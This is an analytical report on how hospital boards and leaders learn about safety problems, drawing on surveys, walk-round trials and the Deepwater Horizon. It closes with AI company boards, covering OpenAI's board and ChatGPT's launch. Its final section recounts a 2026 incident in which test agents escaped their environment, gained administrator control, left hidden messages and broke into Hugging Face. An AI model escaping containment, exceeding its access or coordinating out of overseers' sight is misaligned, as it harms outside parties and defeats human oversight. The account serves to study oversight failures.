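Chambers, Smith and colleagues later surveyed board members, between December 2015 and May 2016, and received 381 replies. At least one came from 90% of hospital trusts, but only a fifth of the people approached answered, and they may have been the ones with most to report. Smith and Chambers (2019) report in *Mid-Staffordshire* that boards had revised their policies on complaints and serious incidents, hired more nurses and made more effort to hear from staff. Most respondents said that quality took priority when it conflicted with money. Chief nurses had also gained influence, and one described her role to the researchers as continuously "pricking the conscience of the board".

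But board members still said they knew more about what mattered to regulators than about what mattered to patients or staff. This answer is more convincing than the favourable ones, because board members had little reason to invent it. It also fits the "priority thickets" that Dixon-Woods and colleagues described. After hiring staff to make wards safer, boards also came under pressure to stay within budget, and by 2017–18 NHS providers had a combined deficit of £991 million.

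Board members at trusts with better inspection ratings said their boards put more emphasis on every purpose the survey asked about. The largest gap was in holding executives to account. Chambers and colleagues take this as a sign that boards' efforts may make a difference. It could also be a halo effect, since people who know inspectors rated their trust "good" are likely to think well of their board. Inspectors judge leadership as well as care, so a good rating does not measure patients' outcomes.

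### Trust and suspicion

Following all this advice to question and check could do harm. Millar, Freeman and Mannion (2015), in *Hospital board oversight of quality and safety*, argue that relying heavily on checking can erode the shared norms on which working relationships depend. Executives who feel that the board distrusts them may become defensive and bring it less bad news, which would leave a suspicious board worse informed than a trusting one. Millar and colleagues favour a balance between checking and trusting, an idea they take from earlier work by Davies and Mannion.

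Several board members made a similar argument from experience. A chair at one of the organisations that Jones and colleagues rated highly said that a board can rely on information only if it trusts the people who provide it, because it cannot review every patient's care. A medical director interviewed by Chambers and colleagues was annoyed when a regulator seemed to hint that "you're daft to trust people", which was the opposite of what the director had always thought.

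The chair is right that no board can check everything, but honest people can still be wrong. The Mid Staffordshire executives who blamed the death rate on coding were sincere, as far as Francis could tell. A board can completely trust its medical director's honesty and still ask someone else to read a sample of case notes.

There is little direct evidence that checking does the damage Millar and colleagues fear. Their study was based on ten interviews with regulators, officials and other national figures, four of whom had sat on healthcare boards, and it did not compare hospitals that checked more with those that checked less. Appleby, where spot checks and reprimands annoyed the nurses, is a better example of the danger, although the leaders there were checking the wards rather than being checked themselves.

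Those ten people didn't mainly want boards to be more trusting either. One warned Millar and colleagues that a board could end up in "a little bubble" of mostly green ratings, with good answers for the rest. Another said that non-executives were afraid of asking clinicians the wrong question. A third complained that boards concentrated on the red ratings and never asked how people kept the green ones green. Asking that would give staff credit for good work and help boards test the green ratings, because a manager who can't answer may not know why the figure is good.

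How a board checks probably matters as much as how often. An annual review of case notes in every department implies less about any one doctor than a review ordered after a tense meeting. Executives may also mind being challenged less than the objection assumes. The executives Chambers and colleagues interviewed generally welcomed challenge from non-executives, and there was a view that it could be even tougher. One chair played devil's advocate to draw out other opinions.

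## Surveys of board chairs, managers and staff

Researchers who sit in on meetings can follow only a few boards at a time, but with questionnaires they can reach hundreds. They can then estimate how common an over-optimistic view is, although they have to rely on what people report about themselves.

### How chairs rated their hospitals

Jha and Epstein (2010), in *Hospital governance and the quality of care*, asked the chairs of US hospital boards about their expertise, priorities and activities. They drew a nationally representative sample of 1,000 hospitals, and 722 chairs replied between November 2007 and January 2008. A Fierce Healthcare news report, *Study*, gives the response rate as 78% (722 of 922).

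The chairs ranked six issues. HealthLeaders, a trade publication, lists them as quality, financial performance, operations, business strategy, patient satisfaction and community benefit. Fewer than half of the chairs put quality in their top two. If they had ranked the issues at random, a third would have done so.

*Quality of care low on hospital boards' priority list* (O'Reilly, 2009) reports that only 44% of survey respondents said quality was among the top two criteria for judging their chief executive. Fewer than two-thirds of the boards discussed clinical quality at every meeting, and most spent less than 20% of their time on it. James Reinertsen, a consultant and former hospital chief executive who had no part in the survey, told O'Reilly that boards tend to think quality and safety are "already pretty good or OK".

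Jha and Epstein later surveyed English chairs and compared the two countries. The figures on experience come from Becker's Hospital Review.

| | US chairs | English chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 722 of 922 (78%) | 132 of 171 (77%) |
| Safety or clinical effectiveness was the board's top priority | 31% | 72% |
| Board members had substantial experience in quality of care | 19% | Nearly a third |
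| Rating of their own hospital's quality | Tended to be much too high | Tended to be much too high |

The last row is the most surprising, because English boards had more expertise and spent more of their time on quality, but their chairs still greatly overestimated how well their hospitals performed. A board that recruits a few experts and spends more time on quality may therefore overestimate its hospital's performance almost as much as before.

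Jha suggests a reason for the American result in The Incidental Economist's *Quality in the board room—not just the operating room—can save lives* (2015). He says that most board members are community leaders who join to support fund-raising, and that they often feel clinical quality is the doctors' job. This can't be the whole explanation, because NHS boards do not exist to raise funds. A simpler explanation is that a chair knows one hospital well and has little to compare it with.

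The chairs may also have been judging more than the researchers' comparison covered. The researchers compared the chairs' ratings with national quality measures, which cover a limited range of care, while a chair might have been thinking of the whole hospital, including how kind the nurses are. That could explain some of the disagreement, but it doesn't obviously explain why the disagreement so consistently favoured the hospital.

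Chairs' accounts of their priorities need similar caution. Although 72% of English chairs said they put safety or effectiveness first, the NHS board minutes that Dixon-Woods and colleagues collected recorded far more innovations in productivity than in safety. Chairs may also misjudge their own expertise. *Getting the board on board* (Joshi and Hines, 2006) surveyed US chairs and chief executives, who disagreed about how well the chairs understood quality.

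### The gap between senior managers and staff

A safety climate survey asks people at every level about the same organisation, so researchers can compare leaders' views with those of frontline staff. Singer, Falwell and colleagues (2008), in *Patient Safety Climate in US hospitals*, analysed 18,361 replies from 92 hospitals, collected between March 2004 and May 2005. They counted an answer as "problematic" if it suggested that a good safety climate was missing, such as a nurse saying that she feared punishment for a mistake. The table gives results from *Perception of patient safety climate in hospitals varies by management level*, a summary by AHRQ, the US government's healthcare research agency.

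| Problematic answers | Senior managers | Frontline staff |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, all professions | 12.4% | 17.6% |
| All questions, nurses | 11.5% | 19.1% |
| All questions, physicians | 16.1% | 17.0% |
| Fear of blame or punishment | 18.8% | 33.8% |
| Safety norms on the unit | 5.5% | 10.3% |

The survey had 38 questions, so an average senior manager gave roughly five problematic answers and an average frontline worker between six and seven. After statistical adjustment, Singer and colleagues put the gap at 4.8 percentage points, with frontline staff 1.4 times as likely as senior managers to give a problematic answer. Supervisors were in between, 3.1 points above senior managers. The differences were consistent but modest, and most answers at every level were favourable.

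Managers also rated safety more positively than clinical staff in other surveys. In *Patient safety climate in general public hospitals in China*, managers gave the lowest share of problematic answers (7.45%) and physicians the highest (10.19%). In *Differences between professionals’ views on patient safety culture*, managers gave hospital management an average score of 3.78 for showing that patient safety was a top priority, compared with 3.19 from practical nurses, but only 23 managers took part.

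People who work more closely with senior managers do not always rate them more positively. *Patient Safety Climate* (Nelson, Stone and colleagues, 2011) compared ratings from the quality director and the person responsible for preventing infections at each of 149 Californian hospitals. The quality directors rated senior managers' engagement with safety slightly lower, at 20.4 against 21.4, although they presumably deal with senior managers more often.

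### Why managers see fewer problems

One explanation is that bad news gets filtered on the way up, as Vaughan's account of structural secrecy would predict. The difference between nurses and physicians supports this. The gap was 7.6 points for nurses but only 0.9 for physicians. Nurses who become senior managers usually stop treating patients, while most physicians who become senior managers continue. Direct contact with the work may keep physician-managers informed. They may also still think of themselves mainly as physicians and feel less need to defend management.

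About 30% of respondents had encountered at least one instance of unsafe care, and this percentage varied little between senior managers, supervisors and frontline staff. Managers evidently knew that unsafe care happened, so filtering cannot account for everything. They differed much more from their staff on fear of blame, which is harder for managers to notice because frightened people seldom tell them about it.

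Another explanation is self-serving judgement. Senior managers who are asked whether senior management takes safety seriously are rating themselves. If this were the main cause, the gap should appear mainly in questions about management, but Singer and colleagues found consistent differences on seven of the eight aspects of climate they measured. Self-serving judgement could still explain this if managers feel responsible for all of those aspects.

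Managers' answers may also differ from staff's for legitimate reasons. Some of the gap on fear of blame could reflect a real difference, because people who hand out discipline have less reason to fear it. Managers also see more of the hospital than any nurse does. Imagine a hospital with ten wards of equal size, eight safe and two unsafe. If all the staff answer correctly about their own ward, 20% of their answers will be problematic. Senior managers who know all ten wards might each say, also correctly, that the hospital is mostly safe, so none of their answers will be problematic. A board that hears only from the managers will not learn about the two unsafe wards.

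The explanations probably all contribute, but the survey cannot show how much each one does. A related study by Singer, Lin and colleagues (2009), *Relationship of safety climate and safety performance in hospitals*, is relevant to whose answers a board should follow. It compared climate scores from 91 hospitals with a measure of possible harm from Medicare records, adjusted for how ill the patients were. The measure included bed sores, bleeding after operations and infections caught in hospital, according to AHRQ's *Hospitals with better safety climates have fewer events*. Patients had a lower risk of these events where frontline staff had a better opinion of the climate, but senior managers' opinions did not predict the risk.

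This is a good reason to ask the staff, but weaker evidence that managers are out of touch than it seems. A hospital has far fewer senior managers than frontline staff, so the managers' average answer is less reliable. If ten managers and 160 staff reply, and opinions vary equally within both groups, the managers' average is four times as uncertain. Statistical noise could therefore partly explain the missing association.

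AHRQ also reports that the hospitals with the widest gaps between managers' and staff's scores tended to have the worst safety climates. This is partly arithmetic, because frontline staff supply most of the answers. If managers' scores are similar everywhere, a hospital whose staff give low scores will have both a poor overall score and a wide gap. The finding is still useful to a board, because it means that managers' answers did not worsen as much as those of their staff.

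### Openness before and after the Francis report

Those surveys each covered a single point in time. *Openness in the NHS* (McCarthy, Dawson and Martin, 2020) followed English trusts over about a decade to see whether staff and patients noticed more openness after the 2013 report of the public inquiry into Mid Staffordshire. It took ten measures from national surveys of NHS staff, hospital inpatients and users of community mental health services, and compared their yearly change before and after 2013.

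The clearest improvement was in how staff rated the fairness and effectiveness of incident reporting. This score combines seven questions, including whether the trust punishes people involved in errors and whether it acts to stop errors happening again. It rose from 3.36 out of 5 in 2007 to 3.73 in 2017, by about 0.02 a year before 2013 and 0.06 a year after. By 2017 it was about 0.16 points higher than if the earlier trend had continued. This difference is small in absolute terms but larger than the standard deviation between trusts, which is only 0.12.

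Staff were less positive about their senior managers. In 2008, 26% agreed with at least three of four favourable statements, such as that senior managers act on staff feedback. By 2017, the share had risen to 33%. The rise was faster after 2013, but McCarthy and colleagues could not rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

Patients' answers were mixed. In the statistical model, inpatients' scores for being involved in decisions rose by 0.4 points a year before 2013 and 0.8 points a year after. Those rates would add up to about six points between 2004 and 2016, but the average score rose by only two, from 71 to 73, so there is reason for some caution about the yearly figures. The score for finding a member of staff to talk to about worries fell from 61 to 56 over the same period, although the decline had stopped by 2013.

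In mental health services, the score for being treated with respect and dignity fell from 92 in 2007 to 83 in 2017, with most of the drop between 2013 and 2014. McCarthy and colleagues warn that their models fitted the mental health data poorly. A fall this sudden could reflect a change in the survey or in who answered it, as well as a change in care.

The analysis also cannot show that the Francis report caused the improvements. Every trust was exposed to it, so there was no comparison group, and a major reorganisation of the NHS took effect in April 2013. Staff who had heard a lot about openness may have answered differently even if nothing had changed on their ward. Response rates also fell, from 54% to 45% in the staff survey and from 38% to 26% in the mental health survey. The scores measure openness as people experienced it, so they do not show whether more open trusts gave better care.

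### Board practices and the quality of care

Several American surveys examined how hospital boards related to quality of care. In Jha and Epstein's survey, hospitals whose boards made quality a priority did better on national quality measures, according to HealthLeaders. Jha and Epstein found a generally weaker association between board engagement and performance in England. Perhaps English boards were too alike for differences to show, or board engagement matters less than the American results suggest.

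A 2009 survey by Jiang and colleagues asked about specific practices at 490 US hospitals. The systematic review *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety* reports their results. The process score draws on 20 measures of how hospitals treated patients. The mortality score is adjusted for patients' risk, and a lower score is better.

| Board practice | Process score, with and without | Mortality score, with and without |
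|---|---|---|
| Quality is a specific item at board meetings | 83.2% and 78.5% | 6.5 and 8.6 |
| The board has a quality committee | 83.8% and 80.2% | 6.2 and 7.9 |
| Executives' evaluations depend partly on quality and safety | 83.1% and 80.4% | 6.6 and 7.6 |
| The board hears about corrective action after adverse events | 82.5% and 81.8% | 7.0 and 6.6 |

The differences in the first three rows were statistically significant. Those in the last row, on hearing about corrective action, were not, even though this sounds closest to problem-sensing. Hospitals with more adverse events may have more corrections to report. The question also did not separate candid accounts from action plans like those Mid Staffordshire attached to each complaint.

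Tsai, Jha and colleagues (2015), in *Hospital Board and Management Practices are Strongly Related to Hospital Performance*, studied managers as well as boards. Using surveys from the United States and England, they scored boards on matters such as how often they discussed quality, whether they used dashboards and whether the chief executive's pay depended on safety. They scored the heads of clinical services on operations, monitoring, setting targets and managing staff. Hospitals gave better care when their managers scored higher, and managers scored higher in hospitals whose boards did.

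Relias Media reports that hospitals whose boards scored above the median had an average management score of 2.98, compared with 2.70 for the rest, and that a board score one standard deviation higher went with a management score about 0.3 standard deviations higher. If both scores follow a normal distribution, a hospital whose board scores higher than 84% of others would be expected to have managers who score higher than about 62%. This association is moderate, and it covers only boards and managers, not effects on patients.

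Relias Media nevertheless wrote that the effect of leadership on quality had been "proven and quantified". Tsai was more careful, telling Boivin (2015), in *Active Hospital Boards Linked to Better Clinical Outcomes*, that it was unclear exactly how boards affect clinical performance.

Good results could themselves lead boards to spend more time on quality, since directors may be happier to look at pleasant figures. A capable chief executive could also both improve the wards and organise the board's agenda, which Jha and Epstein's survey doesn't rule out. Or a hospital in financial trouble may cut nurses while its board spends most of its meetings on the budget, as happened at Mid Staffordshire. In that case, boards that neglected quality would oversee worse care even if board attention made no difference.

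None of these surveys tested whether changing what a board does changes care. The figures in the table compare hospitals that already had a quality committee with hospitals that did not, so they do not show that a board could cut its hospital's mortality score from 7.9 to 6.2 by setting one up. Measuring the effect of a new committee would require a trial, or a study that followed hospitals before and after they set one up, alongside similar hospitals that did not.

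## Field trials of leaders' visits to the front line

The surveys left open whether changing what leaders do makes any difference. Researchers have tested this mostly with walk-rounds.

### How a walk-round works

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a US organisation, started Executive WalkRounds in 1999. *Patient Safety Policy in Long-Term Care* (van Dusseldorp, Hamers and colleagues, 2014) describes the original version, in which a senior executive visited part of the hospital for about an hour each week with a patient safety manager, someone from the quality department and a pharmacist. They met nurses and any other available staff in an open area and asked whether staff had been able to care for patients safely that week, whether there had been any near misses, and whether people who made errors always reported them. The visitors promised confidentiality and recorded the answers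 on a worksheet.

The visits are supposed to get problems fixed. When van Dusseldorp and colleagues adapted walk-rounds for Dutch nursing homes and other long-term care, they had the visiting team agree on improvements after each visit, solve urgent problems within 24 to 48 hours and return six months later. The visitors could not cancel a walk-round, though the ward could in an emergency.

Leaders normally announce walk-rounds in advance, whereas some NHS leaders favoured surprise visits. Notice matters less when visitors rely on what staff tell them than when they rely on what they see, but a ward manager who knows the date can still influence who is on duty.

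### The Houston trial

*The effect of executive walk rounds on nurse safety climate attitudes* (Thomas, Sexton and colleagues, 2005) reports a trial at a 711-bed teaching hospital in Houston, in which 11 units were randomly assigned to receive walk-rounds and 12 to carry on as usual. Six executives each visited units they supervised, three times in about three months. They asked questions such as "Have we harmed any patients recently?" and encouraged everyone present to tell two colleagues about the session. By the time of the follow-up survey, the hospital had addressed eight of the 12 themes that staff raised, including illegible medication orders and badly maintained beds.

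The visits made no detectable difference to nurses' attitudes to safety. On a 100-point scale, nurses in the visited units averaged 78.3 afterwards, compared with 77.9 in the others. With only 23 units, the trial could have missed a modest effect, but the hoped-for spread of benefits to colleagues of the nurses who attended did not appear.

Thomas and colleagues nevertheless concluded that walk-rounds had a positive effect on the nurses who took part. These nurses averaged 81.0, against 74.9 for nurses in the other units who had not attended a session. They were also more likely to agree that senior leaders listened to them (71% against 54%). But this comparison is not randomised. All the visits were in the daytime, so attendance depended mainly on whether a nurse worked days or nights, and some nurses may have stayed away because they were too busy or uninterested.

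The averages are another reason for doubt. If nurses in the unvisited units averaged 77.9 overall, and the 198 who had not attended a session averaged 74.9, the rest must have averaged above 80. Some of the rest had attended a session while working on another unit, and some were unsure whether they had. Leaving them all out made the gap much wider than the one between whole units.

### A larger trial with a disappointing result

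Tucker and Singer (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, tested a more ambitious programme in 24 US hospitals, drawn at random from a random sample of 92. These hospitals were not volunteers whose managers already liked the idea, so the results are more useful for judging walk-rounds as a general policy.

The programme started in January 2005 and lasted 18 months. In each round, four senior managers visited the same work area, such as an emergency department or an intensive care unit. Each watched a different person or process for 30 minutes to two hours. Senior managers were also meant to hold a meeting where staff could discuss safety, but only half of the areas had one. They then met the area's manager and some of its staff to decide which problems to tackle. A round took about three months, and on average hospitals completed one round in each of four areas.

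Tucker and Singer surveyed nurses before and after the programme. Four questions were about whether quality and safety were improving, and nurses answered each on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Programme | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals drawn | 24 | 68 |
| Hospitals analysed | 20 | 48 |
| Work areas in the main analysis | 56 | 138 |
| Average score in 2004 | 3.78 | 3.8 |
| Average score in 2006 | 3.69 | 3.8 |

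After adjustment for hospital size, type of work area, a low starting score and a few other factors, the programme areas did 0.17 points worse than the comparison areas. The standard error was 0.08, so the plausible range runs from almost no effect to a fall of about a third of a point. The unadjusted fall of 0.09 in the programme areas was not statistically significant. The trial is fairly good evidence against a substantial average benefit, and weaker evidence that the visits did harm.

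It is also unclear how bad a lower score would be. A nurse who has just helped list 19 hazards in her department may be less inclined to say that safety is improving, and she may be right. A safety officer at one of the hospitals told the researchers that the visits "heighten the awareness among people" and that this awareness becomes a grievance if no action follows. A board that wants to find problems might reasonably accept some loss of contentment among staff.

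Tucker and Singer could not settle the question with data on harm because the hospitals would not share their incident figures. They found no significant association in public clinical data, which became available only after the study had started. They also cite an evaluation by Benning and colleagues (2011), which had data on clinical outcomes and found no improvement from a broader safety programme that included leaders' visits. That evaluation tested the programme as a whole, so it is weak evidence about the visits alone.

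### Did it matter whether leaders fixed the problems?

Changes in score varied widely around the average, from a fall of 2.25 points in one work area to a rise of 1.33 in another. On one ward, the medication room was too small for two nurses to prepare drugs at the same time. Senior managers discussed the problem with the staff and moved the work to a larger room, and the ward's score rose from 3.6 to 4.7. In an emergency department elsewhere, a manager spent an entire staff meeting ranking problems by priority. The department solved none of them, and its score fell from 4.4 to 3.0.

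Such cases suggest that asking about problems and then not acting on them is worse than not asking. In Relias Media's *Popularity of safety walks surges*, Singer warned hospitals that leaders who do this create a "negative spiral around safety culture". But chance probably accounts for part of the spread. Tucker and Singer had answers from only about five nurses per work area, so one or two different respondents could change a score a lot. Of the 15 areas with the largest falls, 11 had started at or above the median, and high scores based on few people tend to drop when measured again.

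The statistical evidence on repairs is mixed:

- Scores improved more where hospitals made a senior manager responsible for a larger share of the problems.
- Scores also improved more where a larger share of the solved problems were easy ones, meaning that staff expected to fix them within 30 days. This result comes from only 24 work areas in eight hospitals.
- Solving more of the most serious and frequent problems made no detectable difference. But about 21 of the 24 areas had solved their top-ranked problem, which left very few unsuccessful areas to compare them with.
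- The share of all problems on which the hospital took action had practically no association with the change in scores.

The last result does not fit easily with the view that repairs are what matter. Perhaps the hospitals counted some weak responses as action. In one emergency department, nine of the recorded solutions were to "educate staff". But Tucker and Singer also had ten outside nurses rate how effective the solutions were, and in the 24 areas where they could check, better ratings were not associated with better scores either.

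The paper also seems to overstate the result for easy problems. It equates a rise of 27 percentage points in their share with a full point on the five-point scale. The regression appears to give that full point for a change from no easy problems to only easy problems, so a rise of 27 percentage points would go with about 0.27 of a point. The same correction reduces the result for senior managers from 0.79 to about 0.18.

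Tucker and Singer also did not randomly assign hospitals to fix more problems or to choose easier ones. A well-run department might both fix problems quickly and have nurses who think it is improving. Their explanation, that visits fail when leaders look for problems without fixing them, fits the interviews and common sense, but nobody has tested it directly. A trial could do so by sending leaders to every ward and giving a randomly chosen half of the wards a budget and a named executive to fix the problems the leaders found.

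### Later studies

Later research on feedback has the same weakness. The review *High performing hospitals* summarises a survey of 706 hospital units by Schwendimann and colleagues, which compared units where at least 60% of staff had experienced a walk-round with units where fewer had. The first group had a better safety climate, and its staff more often heard what leaders had done as a result of the visits. This suggests that visits and feedback tend to go together with a good climate, but leaders may visit more often and report back more readily where relations are already good.

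Research since 2020 has not filled the gap. *Changes in Patient Safety Culture Alongside Leadership WalkRounds in Shaqra General Hospital* reports higher scores in nine areas of safety culture at a Saudi hospital in 2025 than in 2023. The hospital ran another initiative over the same period, and the study had no comparison group. Staffing and pace of work remained the lowest-scoring area, which is unsurprising because an executive can order a new bed after a visit far more easily than hire ten nurses. The study did not show that harm to patients fell.

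In Italy, Ferrara, Pascale and colleagues (2024) piloted a new model of the visits in *Is It Still Time for Safety Walkaround?*, but only to test its feasibility. A wider review of hospital management, *What is the relationship between hospital management practices and quality of care?*, found 25 acceptable studies through a search in October 2024, of which only three tested an intervention. There is probably no large, recent trial of walk-rounds yet with deaths or injuries as the outcome.

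### The tour of the Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 people. Four senior managers were touring the rig at the time, two from the oil company BP and two from the rig's owner, Transocean. Hopkins (2011), in *Management walk-arounds*, reconstructed their visit, mostly from the transcript of the official inquiry.

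The managers had arrived about seven hours earlier, partly to emphasise the importance of safety. All four had worked as drilling engineers or rig managers. During those hours the crew missed or misread several signs that oil and gas were forcing their way up the well. Hopkins argues that the managers would almost certainly have recognised the signs and stopped the work if they had paid attention to the well.

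The visitors focused on injuries. The rig had gone seven years without an injury that cost anyone time off work, and they had come partly to congratulate the crew on this. According to Future Media Training's *Process Safety v Personal Safety*, one of them asked whether a trip hazard he had seen on another rig was present on this one. They also asked about hand injuries, because both companies were campaigning to reduce them.

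The visitors asked sensible questions about real hazards and were willing to find faults, but they could learn almost nothing from the answers about the risk of a blowout. A crew that wears gloves and keeps the walkways clear can still lose control of a well, so a good injury record should barely change anyone's estimate of that risk. BP already had an example from its Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005. Insurance Journal (2012), citing the findings of US accident investigators, reported that contract workers there had just returned from a lunch celebrating their excellent injury record.

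Hopkins may be too confident about what the visitors would have noticed. He knew which readings mattered, but the people whose job was to watch the well had misread them. If the managers had only asked whether the well was under control, the crew would probably have sincerely said yes. To learn more, the managers would have had to look at the readings themselves or ask how the crew knew.

Bud's Offshore Energy's *Two items from yesterdays CG BOEM Macondo hearings* (2010), a post on an offshore safety blog, argues that the crew should not have had a group of executives distracting them that night, and that companies should allow such visits only during low-risk work. Hopkins, by contrast, wants visitors to concentrate on the most dangerous work. A company could reconcile these views by sending one qualified person to observe risky operations and saving executive tours for low-risk periods.

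Hopkins also mentions that some companies require a set number of site visits in their senior managers' performance agreements. This gets managers out of the office, but they can meet the target without learning anything.

### Whether the trials contradict the advice to go and see

Health bodies in the United States and Britain have promoted walk-rounds, and the hospital inquiries give boards good reason to visit the front line. Keogh's teams, who were looking for unsafe care, found wards short of nurses by visiting at night and at weekends. The trials by Thomas and colleagues and by Tucker and Singer do not rebut the case for such visits, because they mainly measured whether visits improved the opinions of staff.

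Tucker and Singer's programme looks like a productive way to find problems, since the hospitals recorded 1,245 of them. Nobody counted how many were new to the leaders, or how many were missing from incident reports and dashboards. Those counts would test problem-sensing much better than the nurses' opinion of whether things were improving. The trials undermine the idea that a leader's presence is enough, and so does Mid Staffordshire, where the chief executive reportedly walked round the wards every morning.

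The advice to repair easy things first also needs care. Nurses notice a bigger medication room within weeks, and small repairs may persuade them that speaking up is worthwhile. But the visitors to the Deepwater Horizon also attended to hazards that were easy to see and fix. A board that judged its walk-rounds by staff satisfaction could rate them a success while a rare, serious danger went unexamined. Tucker and Singer themselves suggest that specialists tackle the largest problems while frontline staff fix the smaller ones.

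They also recommend that organisations act on known problems instead of collecting more reports. This is good advice for a hospital with a long list of unrepaired faults, where another visit would mostly add to it. It suits a board with a short list less well, since the list may be short only because staff have given up reporting.

The visitors in these trials were executives, who could spend money and give orders, so the trials did not test visits by non-executive directors. The Dutch project comes closer because it planned 72 walk-rounds by board-level teams at six organisations, but van Dusseldorp and colleagues did not assign the organisations at random, and their 2014 paper is a research plan without results. A non-executive who hears that the medication room is too small cannot have it moved. If making a senior manager responsible for each problem does help, the non-executive should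 probably leave the ward with the name of an executive who will be responsible for the problem and a date for reporting back to the staff who raised it.

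## What AI company leaders knew: testimony and incident reports

Directors of an AI company would learn little about safety by walking round its offices, because most of what can go wrong happens inside computers, often too fast for anyone to watch. Researchers have sat in on board meetings at NHS trusts, but do not seem to have done so at AI companies. Outsiders know about these boards mostly from court testimony, the companies' own statements and the press.

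These sources need different kinds of caution. A witness in court can be prosecuted for lying and has to answer questions from the other side's lawyers, but may be recalling events from years earlier and may have taken a side since. A company that investigates its own accident has logs timed to the minute, but it decides which findings to publish. Journalists sometimes obtain emails that a company would never release, but their readers rarely see the whole exchange. A lawsuit's opening complaint is the weakest evidence because it sets out what one party hopes to prove.

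### OpenAI's board and the launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The board of a non-profit controlled the company at the time. On 17 November 2023 that board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the staff demanded his return. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

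Helen Toner, one of those directors, gave her reasons on a podcast in May 2024. She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright, as Fortune (2024) reported. According to the transcript in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, she said the directors learned about ChatGPT on Twitter and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said he repeatedly gave them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it practically impossible to know how well those processes worked.

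The claim about safety processes is the most serious for a board trying to oversee safety. Directors could read about ChatGPT on Twitter, but outsiders were unlikely to post that an internal safety review did not work as described. This claim is also the hardest to check, because an outsider would need both Altman's statements and a record of how the processes worked at the time.

Toner repeated part of her account under oath. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company, Altman and others in 2024, accusing them of betraying its non-profit mission, and the case went to trial in California in spring 2026. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, reported that Toner said in recorded testimony that she had found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. Toner said this did not surprise her, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things".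 It led her to believe that Altman was not motivated to help the board do its job. She also said the methods of OpenAI's internal safety board became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, so she evidently learned something about how it worked.

Other former directors supported parts of this account. Shivon Zilis testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that the company released ChatGPT without telling it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Tasha McCauley testified to growing doubts about whether the non-profit's board had meaningful oversight of the company, Piedmont Exedra reported. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she was not a neutral witness. Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision to dismiss Altman. Still, the directors' accounts of the launch agree,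 and Toner had given hers two years before the trial.

The silence about ChatGPT may have been innocent. OpenAI launched it as a research preview, and few people foresaw how popular it would be, so Altman may have thought it too minor to bring to the board. He and two other executives were also directors, so part of the board knew about the launch.

### The other side of the dismissal

Altman said in 2024 that he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers used testimony from several former colleagues to attack Altman's credibility at the trial, and that Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, when a lawyer said that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive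 and a liar, Altman answered that he had heard people say that.

The new board had the law firm WilmerHale review the dismissal. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, and that the old board had acted within its discretion but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the decision. After the podcast, OpenAI said it was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*.

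The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Toner also denied that a frightening technical advance had prompted the dismissal, and blamed a loss of trust. WilmerHale's conclusion is about why the directors acted, so it does not settle whether they had accurate information about safety. Directors who cannot see how a safety process works may have no specific concerns about it.

The trial did not settle whether Altman had been candid with his directors either, because Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's non-profit mission. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

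It is also unclear how hard the old board tried to inform itself. Engadget quotes Toner saying that the directors were seriously discussing dismissing Altman by October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT came out. Public accounts reveal little about what information they had requested during that time, or whether they had sent anyone to check the safety processes without going through him. It is understandable for a part-time director to get used to a poorly informed board, but doing so is close to accepting one. The dismissal at least shows that the directors were not reassured by ChatGPT's success, which had made OpenAI famous.

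### Warning signs before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps using software tools. OpenAI published its main account on 26 August in the statement *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. The table combines the two.

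| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people at OpenAI knew and did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training left each other messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw an agent doing both |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about the research environment | Responders traced the activity to a hacking test in which agents were exchanging messages. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
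| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocked out a shared internal system | Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control. They took the system offline and closed the weaknesses they had found |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed | The leaders handling the incident did not yet understand what the agents' messages meant |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody noticed |
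| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Another security alert led OpenAI to the agents | Staff stopped the tests and connected them with the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its involvement | |

News reports gave different impressions of what OpenAI knew. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that the company knew in late May that its models were reaching the internet. Fortune (2026) emphasises that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. Both are accurate, but only one team knew in May, and the leaders who had to decide what to do in July did not have that team's information.

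This resembles Vaughan's structural secrecy, because what one team saw did not spread beyond that team for about six weeks. The gap after 27 June is harder to explain this way, because the people who investigated that alert worked on security incidents themselves. Eight days later, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board the agents had improvised.

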